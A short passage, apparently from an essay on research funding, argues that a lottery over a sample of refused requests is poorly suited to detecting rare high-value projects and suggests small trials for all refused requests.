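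The test is poorly suited to finding rare payoffs. If one refused request in 1,000 would have led to a great discovery, a sample of 100 will include none of them about 90% of the time. If it includes one, the average return will look far too high. Limiting the lottery to requests just above the cutoff, as the Manila lender did with its marginal applicants, would make this worse, because the most ambitious projects probably involve much larger requests. Headquarters would learn more about those projects by giving every refused request a small trial than by funding a few in full.
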